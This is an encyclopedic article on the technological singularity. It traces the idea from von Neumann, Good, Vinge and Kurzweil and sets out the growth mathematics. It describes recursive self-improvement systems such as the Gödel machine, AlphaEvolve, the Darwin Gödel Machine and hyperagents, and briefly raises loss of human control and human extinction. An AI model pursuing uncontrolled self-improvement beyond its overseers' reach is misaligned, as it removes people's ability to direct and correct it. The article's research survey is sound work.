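# The technological singularity: recursive self-improvement, loss of human control, and the research said to be needed first

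## What is the technological singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event after which people can no longer control or predict technological change, usually because machines have surpassed human intelligence. In the best-known version, people build a machine that designs machines better than they can. That machine designs a better one, which designs a still better one, and human ability soon falls far behind. The mathematician John von Neumann talked of a "singularity" in history before his death in 1957. The statistician I. J. Good described the self-improving machine in 1965, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge connected the word with such machines in the early 1980s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in 2005. By 2026 some heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, were announcing that the singularity had begun.

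People who take the singularity seriously disagree about what has to come before it. Some researchers have held that nobody could build a machine capable of bringing it about, or keep control of one, without first working out how machines should represent knowledge and how the parts of a mind fit together. Whether they were right depends a good deal on which of the several claims called "the singularity" they meant.

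### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of the term is second-hand. Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark is one sentence in a long article, directly after a different worry of von Neumann's, that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science. Ulam mentioned no date and no intelligent machines. "Essential singularity" is also a term in complex analysis for a kind of point near which a function behaves wildly, but nothing in the passage suggests that the two mathematicians meant more than a figure of speech.

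Good (1965) introduced the idea of an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defining it as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

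Good was partly answering B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence when it was easier to make human brains the usual way. Good accepted this economic argument for a machine of only human-level intelligence. But he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. His reply depends on that figure, which implies that engineers would have no natural reason to stop at human intelligence, but he did not explain how he arrived at it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

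The name comes from Vinge, who recalled first using "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, in an interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*. His own list of essays, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, dates his first use in print to a short opinion piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. There he compared the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, which outsiders cannot see into. He was writing partly as a novelist, and thought that novelists who tried to extrapolate honestly could no longer set a story more than a century ahead unless a nuclear war in between slowed things down.

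*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a NASA symposium, lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Three of the four depend largely on better hardware. Based on the steady trend in hardware, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He compared the change to the step from animals to humans. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Minds that ran such experiments even faster would be roughly as far ahead of humans as humans are of animals.

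Vinge also distinguished his idea of the singularity from von Neumann's, which he thought referred to ordinary progress that had become very fast. For Vinge, the superhuman mind was the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed.

Kurzweil dated two events in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He predicts that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", as quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay on a University of Southern California website. He expects that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, and he calls this merger the Singularity. He bases both dates on the "law of accelerating returns", a trend in which each advance speeds up the next.

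These forecasts are hard to compare because they date different things. Good predicted the construction of one machine in the twentieth century, and it wasn't built. Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence by any route, and the period he gave ends in 2030. Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 is close to what Good and Vinge were forecasting, but his prediction for 2045 is about what people will have become by then. The sixteen-year gap makes little sense on Good's reasoning, because once a machine can do everything a human can, including design machines, the intelligence explosion should already be under way.

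### Three claims under one name

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded, the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished three schools of thought that people confuse because they share the word "singularity". He gave each a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" one.

Kurzweil's school is called accelerating change. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up because each advance helps produce later ones, so the next few decades will bring more change than the last few did, and more than people expect. Its strong claim adds that this change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given technology will arrive.

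The event horizon view of the singularity comes from Vinge. He argues that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, so a future shaped by better minds will differ from the present in kind, not just in having more advanced gadgets. In its strong form, the claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future. To predict where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, and the same applies to predicting any mind smarter than the forecaster's.

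Good and Yudkowsky hold the intelligence explosion view. On this view, intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If the average were 0.9, a single breakthrough would yield ten improvements in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) before the process died out. At 1.1, the fiftieth round alone would contain more than a hundred improvements, and the total would keep growing until something outside the loop, such as a physical limit, stopped it.

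The core claims are compatible, but Yudkowsky complained that the strong ones contradict each other. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict the computers of 2099. A believer in the event horizon must object that the forecaster is trying to outguess minds far better than his own, and a believer in the explosion that the curve came from human engineers working at human speed and will bend sharply upward once the engineers are machines.

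The event horizon and explosion claims also conflict, since saying that machines will improve themselves rapidly until they reach physical limits is a prediction about what superhuman minds will do. The strong horizon claim seems the less plausible of the two. A poor chess player could not have predicted Deep Blue's individual moves but could still have bet sensibly on who would win, because it is possible to know something about the outcome without knowing the steps. Vinge did not treat the horizon as absolute either, since much of his 1993 essay discusses what might lie past it, including human extinction.

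Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) counted nine meanings in the literature, though it too found three main groups, much the same as Yudkowsky's. Regardless of group, a singularity might be local, with one system or small group advancing much faster than the rest, or global, with the whole economy speeding up. It could also happen on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. More recently, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divided the explosion by how much of the production chain AI has to improve: software alone, software and chip design, or software, chip design and chip manufacture. This division makes the claim easier to test, because software can improve in months while factories take years to build.

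### What becomes infinite, and what does not

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no well-defined value, often because it goes to infinity. The metaphor of a technological singularity rests on a real difference between two kinds of growth, although some critics have dismissed the idea because nothing in the physical world becomes infinite.

A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at fixed intervals. The mathematician Sarah Hart (2026), in *News just in*, gives the standard example of bacteria with unlimited food, where one becomes two, then four, then eight, with the same few hours between doublings. The numbers become enormous but are finite at any date. Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first takes ten years, the second five, the third two and a half, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years, because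 10 + 5 + 2.5 + ... = 20. An exponential and a hyperbolic quantity that both start at 1 and double in the first decade compare as follows.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 4.0 | 200 |
| 19.99 | 4.0 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 4 | no finite value |
| 100 | 1,024 | the curve has ended |

Sandberg uses one equation to cover both cases. Let *x* be the level of technology or knowledge, and let it grow at the rate *g·x^φ*, where *g* sets the pace and the exponent *φ* (phi) measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. When *φ* equals 1, growth is exponential. When *φ* is even slightly above 1, *x* reaches infinity at a finite date. If *x* starts at 1 and initially grows at 5 percent a year, that date is 20 years away with *φ* = 2 (the hyperbola in the table), 200 years away with *φ* = 1.1, and 2,000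 years away with *φ* = 1.01. With *φ* = 0.9, *x* never reaches infinity, and after 200 years it is about 1,000, compared with 22,000 for the exponential.

World population once followed an explosive growth curve. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a formula to 24 historical estimates, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives the doubling times it implies: about thirty years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. Each doubling takes roughly half the remaining time. The formula matched the real figures only until the 1990s.

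A model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg summarises, shows how such a curve can arise. More people have more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and if incomes stay at subsistence, the population's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. This loop weakened when families began to have fewer children and invest more in each, which is the systems theorist Francis Heylighen's explanation for the departure from the curve. This history can support arguments both for and against a singularity. It shows that a hyperbolic trend can hold for centuries and still break well before the date at which it would reach infinity. But the link that broke was the one from wealth to population growth, and machines that can do research would multiply by copying, so their numbers would not depend on families' choices about having children.

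Hardly anyone means the infinity literally. Luis Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads the 1960 article as a tongue-in-cheek argument that societies would find some way to regulate their numbers, and *Time* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe in the infinite outcome. Kurzweil's law contains no infinity. Even in its strongest form, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially, the curve is very steep but has a finite value on every date. Vinge borrowed his picture from black holes, and his singularity is the point where the forecaster's model fails. Yudkowsky came closer to the literal sense in 1996. In his sketch, ever faster computers design their successors in ever shorter times, and computing power becomes infinite after four years, but only if no physical limit intervenes. Sandberg could name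 only one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler, whose "Omega Point" theory has an infinite amount of information at the end of a collapsing universe.

Growth has physical limits. By Sandberg's figures, a one-kilogram object a metre in size can hold at most about 10^43 bits, and the volume of space that a civilisation can reach grows only with the cube of time, which any exponential eventually overtakes. Some economists also rule out equations with *φ* above 1, arguing that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg thinks this rules out too much, because a model can describe growth well for a long time and fail only near its singular date, when factors it left out become important. The predicted infinity then shows roughly when to expect a change of regime. This reading seems sensible, and it leaves the practical question of whether *φ* is above 1 for research done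 by machines, and for how long.

### The vocabulary of self-improvement and of groundwork

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves its own ability to make further improvements, or designs successors that are better at designing successors. A program that tunes itself to play better chess does not qualify, because playing better chess does not make it better at tuning. An intelligence explosion is the rapid, accelerating rise in machine intelligence that recursive self-improvement would produce if the returns were high enough. It would start from a seed AI, a system designed to understand and modify itself. The seed AI need not be brilliant as long as it is good at that task. Superintelligence, the expected result, is an intellect far above the best humans in nearly every field, which is close to what Good meant by ultraintelligence.

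The terms used for this groundwork come from an older part of AI research. In computing, an ontology is an explicit specification of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. (Philosophers use the word for the study of what exists, and AI safety researchers use it for the categories in which a system models the world.) In *Outlines of a Model of General Ontology*, Károly Varasdi, Gyarmathy and colleagues (2007) start from a much-quoted definition by the computer scientist Thomas Gruber, "an explicit, formal specification of a conceptualization", and add that the parties who communicate must accept it. In their own ontology, for example, every physical entity has a surface and a mass; every surface has a colour, a shape and an extent; and a cat is a physical entity.

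Knowledge representation is the study of how to store facts and rules in a form from which a machine can draw conclusions. A program given general facts about cats, and told that Tom is a cat, can work out that Tom has a mass and a colour, though nobody typed in either. It cannot work out which colour, because that depends on Tom. Cats have tails, but a Manx cat may not, so the program needs some rules that hold without exception and others that hold only by default. Varasdi and colleagues build that distinction into their design. They note that ontologies for a narrow trade are fairly easy to write and that general ones are harder.

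A cognitive system is a program that combines perception, memory, learning, reasoning and action. For example, a household robot might see a cat asleep on a chair, remember that the cat scratched it last week, infer that lifting the chair would wake the cat, clean the rest of the room first, and learn to start there next time. The stored rules about cats are one component of this system. Its cognitive architecture is the fixed overall design that determines how the camera, memory, reasoning and wheels pass information to one another.

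### Prerequisite for what?

"Research on these things has to come first" can mean that nobody will build a human-level machine without it. Good's 1965 paper contains an early version of this claim. To design an ultraintelligent machine, he wrote in its second sentence, "we need to understand more about the human brain or human thought or both". But he thought the amount of research needed depended on the method. If engineers wrote meanings into the machine using a "canonical language", they would first have to solve all the problems of semantics. The method he favored was a large artificial neural network, which might pick up semantics from reward and punishment, much as a child does, and its teachers would need no more theory of meaning than a child's teachers need.

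The phrase can also mean that without the groundwork, self-improvement will not compound, even in a machine that is already intelligent. Human-level intelligence does not guarantee the ability to redesign oneself, since humans cannot redesign their own brains. They do not understand them well enough and have no means of editing them. A machine might be in the same position. Vinge described a similar failure across whole industries in his account of how the singularity might not happen. Engineers cannot automate the design work that better hardware requires, performance levels off, and the world has very powerful computers but no runaway self-improvement. On this reading, the groundwork is whatever lets a system represent its own design well enough to improve it repeatedly.

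The groundwork may instead be needed to keep control. People who want a machine to protect something have to specify that thing in terms the machine will still use after it has rebuilt its picture of the world. This is a problem about ontologies, whether or not anyone wrote the machine's first ontology by hand. This version of the claim could be true even if a machine needed no hand-written knowledge to become intelligent or improve itself. In that case, the lack of this research would not delay the singularity, and people could reach it without the means to direct it.

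## How could a machine improve its own ability to improve?

An optimizing compiler rewrites programs to run faster. It is itself a program, so an engineer can run it on its own code. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, suggested that the first pass might make the compiler 20 percent faster and the second 3 percent, and that after a few more passes the code would probably stop changing. The compiler would have improved only its speed, and a fast compiler finds the same optimizations as a slow one. To keep improving, it would have to get better at finding them.

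### Changing, improving, and improving at improving

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, distinguishes three levels of change. The first is self-modification without improvement, as when a computer virus rewrites its own code to escape detection. At the second level, a genetic algorithm improves by breeding and selecting candidate solutions against a fixed measure of success, but he expects it to make the easy gains early and then slow down because its basic method rarely changes. The third level, recursive self-improvement, is the only one that could replace the original algorithm with a fundamentally different one several times over. In 2015 he knew of no working example of it.

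Giving a machine more memory doesn't count as recursive self-improvement, but a machine designing a faster kind of memory would. Yampolskiy also distinguishes direct self-improvement, where the system makes all the changes itself, from indirect self-improvement, where several AI systems, or people and AI systems together, make them.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes separate tests for different levels of improvement, which are easy to confuse. A school offers an analogy. If a pupil's marks go up, behaviour has improved. To show that a textbook has improved, a researcher has to give the old and new editions to equally ignorant pupils, with the same hours of study, and compare their marks. To show that the textbook's author has improved, the researcher has to give the author examples of pupils' mistakes that the author has not learned from before, and see whether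 the resulting textbook teaches better. Most published results concern the first level, behaviour. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robots and other agents that act in an environment, found few systems that update their own process of improvement.

### Reasons the process might stall

Yampolskiy lists many obstacles to self-improvement, of varying strength. One is the physical limits on computing, but he concedes that machines are far from those limits and that a machine approaching them would seem superintelligent to people anyway. Another is that some problems leave no room for improvement. Programmers have solved checkers, for example, so no intelligence could play it better than existing programs do.

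The practical obstacles seem more serious. A change that improves a system's chess may worsen its poker, and a person or program has to decide whether that is progress. A system trying to become more intelligent would need a test for intelligence above its own level, which nobody has. Bugs that do no harm at first are hard to notice, and they could accumulate over successive versions until they corrupt the code that judges the next one. A system may also be too complex to understand itself, just as a squirrel can't understand its own brain, and each improvement might make this problem worse.

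He also reports weaker arguments that recursive self-improvement is impossible. One of them starts with a program that cannot solve a certain problem. If the program could rewrite itself into one that can, the rewriting would be part of its own solution, so it could solve the problem after all, a contradiction. But the same reasoning would prove that a child who can't read will never learn to. It shows only that a program's abilities, given unlimited time, include those of every successor it could write. The successor might still be far faster, needing a second where the original needs a century.

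Matt Mahoney proved that a self-improving program can gain only about log *n* digits of information by its *n*th version, because anyone who has the first version and the number *n* can rerun the process and recover version *n*, and *n* takes about log *n* digits to write. The bound holds for a program that takes in nothing from outside, but it measures information rather than skill. Programs have reached superhuman play at Go by playing against themselves, starting from little more than the rules.

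### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the strictest design for a self-improving program. The program can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with a proof searcher, a set of axioms, and an ordinary problem solver, which can be quite poor. Some axioms describe how each instruction changes the state of the hardware, what resources each action uses, what is known about the environment, and the text of the machine's initial program. Another axiom defines the goal as a utility function, such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime. The remaining axioms are the standard ones of arithmetic and probability.

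1. The problem solver deals with the environment while the proof searcher runs alongside it.
2. The searcher tries out short programs that write proofs. Each line of a proof has to be an axiom, a valid inference from earlier lines, or a direct reading of the machine's own state, so no false theorem can get in as long as the axioms are true.
3. These short programs also write candidate replacements for the machine's code.
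4. A checking instruction tests whether the latest line of the proof is the "target theorem": that switching to the candidate at a stated moment has higher expected utility than carrying on with the present code.
5. If it is, and the moment has not passed, the machine hands control to the candidate, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

In the comparison in step 4, keeping the present code includes continuing to search, and so includes every better rewrite the search might find later. A proof that switching now is better therefore shows that waiting for any of those rewrites isn't worth it, and Schmidhuber concludes that each change is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the utility function. The proof must also account for how the change will affect all later changes, so the machine needs no separate supervisor to improve the way it improves itself. The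 machine doesn't have to calculate exact utilities either. If a rewrite doubles the speed of the proof searcher and takes a moment to install, the machine may be able to prove that it is worthwhile without them.

Nobody has built a Gödel machine that does useful work at scale, mainly because of the proof requirement. The first difficulty is the time needed to find a proof. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If there are 50 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10^34. If that program could write a proof in one second, the searcher might take around 10^34 seconds to find it, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. The searcher is still optimal in the usual mathematical sense, which ignores constant factors. A Gödel machine could in principle switch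 to a faster searcher, but it would first have to use the slow one to find a proof justifying the switch.

The other difficulty is that the axioms rarely contain the useful facts. Suppose an engineer wonders whether to give a coding program a new tool for running tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that the answer depends on how the underlying language model was trained, and a tool that suits one set-up may hinder the model in another. Nobody knows how to write axioms from which the answer would follow. Gödel also showed that some true statements have no proof in any given system of axioms, and Löb's theorem makes it hard for a machine to prove that its successor's proofs are trustworthy. Schmidhuber replies that humans cannot do much either when no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists. But engineers adopt unproved changes every day because the tests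 came out well, so his reply is hard to accept.

### Trial instead of proof

Researchers have mostly relied on trial and error, in which a system makes a change to itself, tests it, and keeps it if the score goes up. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO was already revising its own rules of thumb this way in the early 1980s, with his help. Language models have made the method more effective because the code changes they propose are far more likely to work than random ones.

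*AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a system that improves programs by repeatedly changing and testing them. A user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and, usually, an evaluator, which is code that scores proposed solutions. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt. Two of Google's Gemini models propose changes, a fast one for breadth and a stronger one for depth. The evaluator runs and scores the resulting programs, which go into the database for use in later rounds.

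AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, which beat a method from 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in 20 percent. More important for self-improvement, it sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, the model inside AlphaEvolve, by 23 percent. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent, so the system had made its own successor slightly cheaper to build. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), engineers were regularly using the system by May 2026 to help design the company's next AI chips.

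This loop is real but weak. Ten successive savings of 1 percent would cut training time by less than 10 percent, and faster training does not in itself make AlphaEvolve better at finding the next saving. The system rewrites the user's program, not its own search procedure. People also do more than the description suggests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would steer it toward valid solutions.

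The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the method to the program that makes the changes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues began with a simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. A language model reads the parent's test logs and proposes a new feature, which the parent writes into a copy of its own code. The system adds this child to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent, because a poor version may lead to a good one later. In one run, scores dipped twice on the way to the best agent.

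After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had started making several attempts and choosing the best. The improvements carried over to a different model. When the researchers put a newer model into both agents, the starting agent scored 19 percent and the best evolved agent scored 59.5 percent.

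In the most informative comparison, the original agent made all the changes, even after it had produced better agents. The agents improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. So the better agents were also better at producing agents, a property the self-applied compiler lacks. But this worked because the task was coding and rewriting an agent is also coding, whereas getting better at poetry would not have made an agent any better at rewriting itself.

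### Making the improver editable

Several groups have built on this design. It chooses parents by score, but the agent with the best score may not have the best descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges an agent by the results of its whole line of descent, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. In another variant, groups of agents evolve together. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the fifth-best of these agents scored 58.3 percent, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's best scored 56.7 percent.

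In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, hand-written procedure turns test results into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) moved closer to genuine recursion by combining the part that does the task and the part that makes the changes into one program, all of which the system can edit. During the runs, hyperagents wrote a tracker to compare scores across generations and a memory for lessons. In one entry, a hyperagent noted that generation 55 judged research papers accurately but too harshly, generation 64 was better balanced, and the next version should combine them.

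The researchers then tested the improver separately. They took hyperagents that had evolved on two tasks, predicting which papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for training a simulated robot, and had them produce agents for a third task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They allowed 50 attempts and froze the improving part so that it could not improve during the test. The best agent from the original improver typically scored 0, while the best from the evolved improver scored 0.63. Transferring only the improving part gave a score of 0.62, and transferring only the task-solving part gave 0.10.

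This is the best evidence so far that a program has become better at improving programs in general, but two details make the result less impressive. The starting agent scored 0 because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so some of the gain came from fixing that. When the researchers let both systems keep modifying themselves for 200 rounds, the one with the evolved improver reached 0.64 and the one that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. An intelligence explosion would need that gap to keep widening. Starting with the evolved improver saved time, but there's little sign that it raised the level at which progress slowed.

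*Dalek* (2026) cites experiments in which evolving the code around a model did not consistently beat using the same amount of computing to make more attempts at each problem. Part of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain could also come from extra attempts, since making several attempts was one of the methods it found.

| System | What it rewrites | What judges a change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
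| Gödel machine | Any of its own software | A proof | The clock, the incoming data and the rules of the hardware |
| AlphaEvolve | The user's program | A scoring program, usually the user's | The Gemini models during a run, the search procedure and the scoring program |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding agent's tools and working methods | Coding benchmarks | The language model, the benchmarks, the choice of parents and the step that proposes changes |
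| Hyperagents | The agent and its procedure for making changes | Benchmarks in several fields | The language model, the benchmarks and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |

The last three systems don't change the language model, even though it supplies most of the intelligence. According to *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), researchers working on software agents now use "recursive self-improvement" for loops like these, which change only the material around a frozen model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues thought their system could in principle rewrite the scripts that train its model, but they left this out because training takes too much computing power.

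### The loop that produces the next model

The loop that matters most in 2026 does include training. AI systems do the research that produces the next AI system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement does not require a single program to rewrite itself. It can happen across a research system made up of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

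A cycle has five steps. It starts with an idea, for example that a model might learn faster if it saw its training data in a different order. A person or an AI system then writes the code. The third step is to train small models with and without the change, to see whether it helps and whether the benefit grows or shrinks with model size. Changes that pass this test are then used to train a full-sized model. Finally, evaluation shows what the new model can do, where it fails and whether it is safe to use. The failures suggest new ideas, and the new model helps with the next cycle.

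AlphaEvolve's faster calculation for Gemini is one small change that went through this loop. The loop can lead to larger improvements than an evolving coding agent can, because it changes the model itself, and a better model can help with every step. It is also much slower, because training a leading model takes weeks or months, while the Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 agents in about two weeks, or roughly one every four hours. A team can't train 80 leading models and keep the best, so it has to rely on small experiments, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

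Evaluation is the hardest step to hand over completely. Researchers can measure the speed of a calculation exactly, but whether a model has better judgement is partly a matter of opinion, and a loop that optimizes for a poor test will produce models that score well on it but may not have better judgement. Companies now try to measure how much of the development work AI systems do, but that share could grow without the improvement becoming recursive. The sign of recursion would be that each new model makes the next development cycle more productive than the one before.

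### Is there a threshold of self-reference?

Self-improving programs often level off, and Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) offer an explanation in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They argue that improvement can compound only in a system that contains an adequate description of itself. Without one, they expect errors to accumulate and progress to stall.

Von Neumann was puzzled that machine tools make things simpler than themselves, while living things produce offspring at least as complex as they are. He proposed that machines above a critical level of complexity can do what living things do, and he designed an imaginary machine to show how. It has a constructor that can build anything from a blueprint, a copier that duplicates blueprints without interpreting them, a controller, and a blueprint of all three. The controller has the copier duplicate the blueprint and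 the constructor build a new machine from it, then gives the new machine the copy. If a chance change to the blueprint produces a better machine, that machine's descendants inherit the change.

The equivalent for software rests on a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. For any computable procedure *f* that turns programs into other programs, there is a program *e* that behaves exactly as *f*(*e*) does, as if it had access to its own code. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang choose an *f* that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, scores the result and writes a modified version. By the theorem, some program does all this to itself. They conjecture that only a system with this structure can sustain recursive self-modification without human help.

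They look for four abilities in a system: modelling its own workings, using that model to predict its own behaviour, detecting where the predictions are wrong, and changing itself accordingly. They find only fragments of these in current language models. Such models cannot inspect all of their own weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), and their reports about themselves may just echo how people write about AI. They say that crossing the threshold would not guarantee better performance. They cannot measure how far away it is, and they leave open whether it is sharp or gradual.

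The Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents partly fit the conjecture. They can read and edit the code around their model but not the model itself, and they depend on benchmarks that people chose. The hyperagents' progress also levelled off, though a limited set of tasks and a frozen model would explain that just as well. But both systems became better at improving without a complete description of themselves.

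An older program called STOP, which uses a language model to improve the code that does the improving, is a more direct test. *Dalek* reports that STOP's average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models. There seems to have been a threshold of competence, since the program had the same access to its own code in every case and only the model's ability differed.

A related weakness is in the theory's proof that a program with the right structure can eventually turn itself into any other program. One of the supporting lemmas does this by running through every possible string of code in order of length, and being able to reach a better program is not much use if that means trying everything. A complete self-description does not guarantee improvement either, since a program that prints its own source code has one and never improves.

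The research loop also gets around the requirement for a self-description, because the proof of that requirement applies to a self-contained program, and an AI company's research is not one. The company has the training code, the data and all of the model's weights, and it can copy them. It therefore already has the required self-description if the threshold applies to the company as a whole, and if the threshold applies only to the model, the loop can run without the model ever meeting it.

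The company has to run experiments because it does not understand the blueprint well enough to predict what a given change will do. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang similarly describe the missing ingredient as a faithful model of how the system works. Theirs is perhaps the clearest recent version of the claim that a machine must be able to represent its own design before its improvements can compound. Such a model would help, since every correct prediction saves an experiment. But a partly accurate model would also save some experiments, so the benefit should increase gradually. Meanwhile, the machine can find other improvements by trial and error, though this takes more experiments.

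## What are the arguments that a singularity will happen, and do they hold?

Kurzweil expects a singularity because technological change has been speeding up for a very long time and he sees no reason for the acceleration to stop. Good expected an intelligence explosion because a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one. The two arguments are largely independent. If chip makers could no longer fit more transistors on a chip, Kurzweil would need another technology to continue the trend, while Good's argument would still apply, though the process might take longer.

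### Extending the curve

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Both use the products of one stage to make the next, so each stage tends to arrive faster than the last. Success also attracts money and people, which makes the rate of growth itself grow. Any particular method eventually runs out of room, but inventors then switch to another and growth continues. He estimated that the overall pace of progress was doubling every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. (Plain doubling every decade gives about 15,000. His figure is higher because he thinks the doublings are getting quicker too.)

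His best evidence comes from computing. He plotted how much computing speed a thousand dollars would buy, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by 2001. The trend had continued through five successive technologies, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and he expected a sixth to take over when transistors stopped shrinking, by 2019 at the latest. Growth has continued, but more slowly than he projected. The research group Epoch AI found in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022) that the speed per dollar of graphics chips, the kind used for AI, doubled about every two and a half years.

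In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) extends the pattern to the whole history of life. His chart "Countdown to Singularity" plots each milestone by how long ago it happened and how long the next one took to arrive. Two billion years passed between the origin of life and the appearance of complex cells, and fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. On logarithmic scales, the points lie close to a straight line. To show that he had not picked the events to suit his theory, he added fifteen lists of milestones from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and got much the same line.

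### S-curves

The physicist Theodore Modis had collected those lists for his own research, and he disagreed with the conclusions Kurzweil drew from them. He called the book "para-science" in *The Singularity Myth* (2005) and argued his case more fully in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). He argues that natural growth follows an S-curve. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply slowly at first because there are few of them, then quickly, then slowly again as the grass runs out. In the standard equation, the speed of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come. Early on, the curve looks just like an exponential, and the two differ by 15 percent only when growth has reached about 13 percent of its ceiling.

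Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he argues in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that a series of S-curves can add up to a continuing exponential, because the approaching limit of one technology pushes people to find the next. When engineers could not make vacuum tubes any smaller, transistors replaced them. Modis answers that the series will itself follow a larger S-curve. He is probably right, since no physical quantity grows forever, but his argument does not show at what level growth will stop.

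Modis tries to estimate the ceiling by reasoning that a trend that already has a serious impact on society must be at least 7 percent of the way there, so at most a fourteenfold increase remains. This is the weakest step in his argument. Computers already mattered by 1972, when they had guided astronauts to the Moon. Yet by the figures in Thorstad (2024), *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the best chips went from 3,500 transistors that year to 114 billion in 2022, an increase of about 33 million times.

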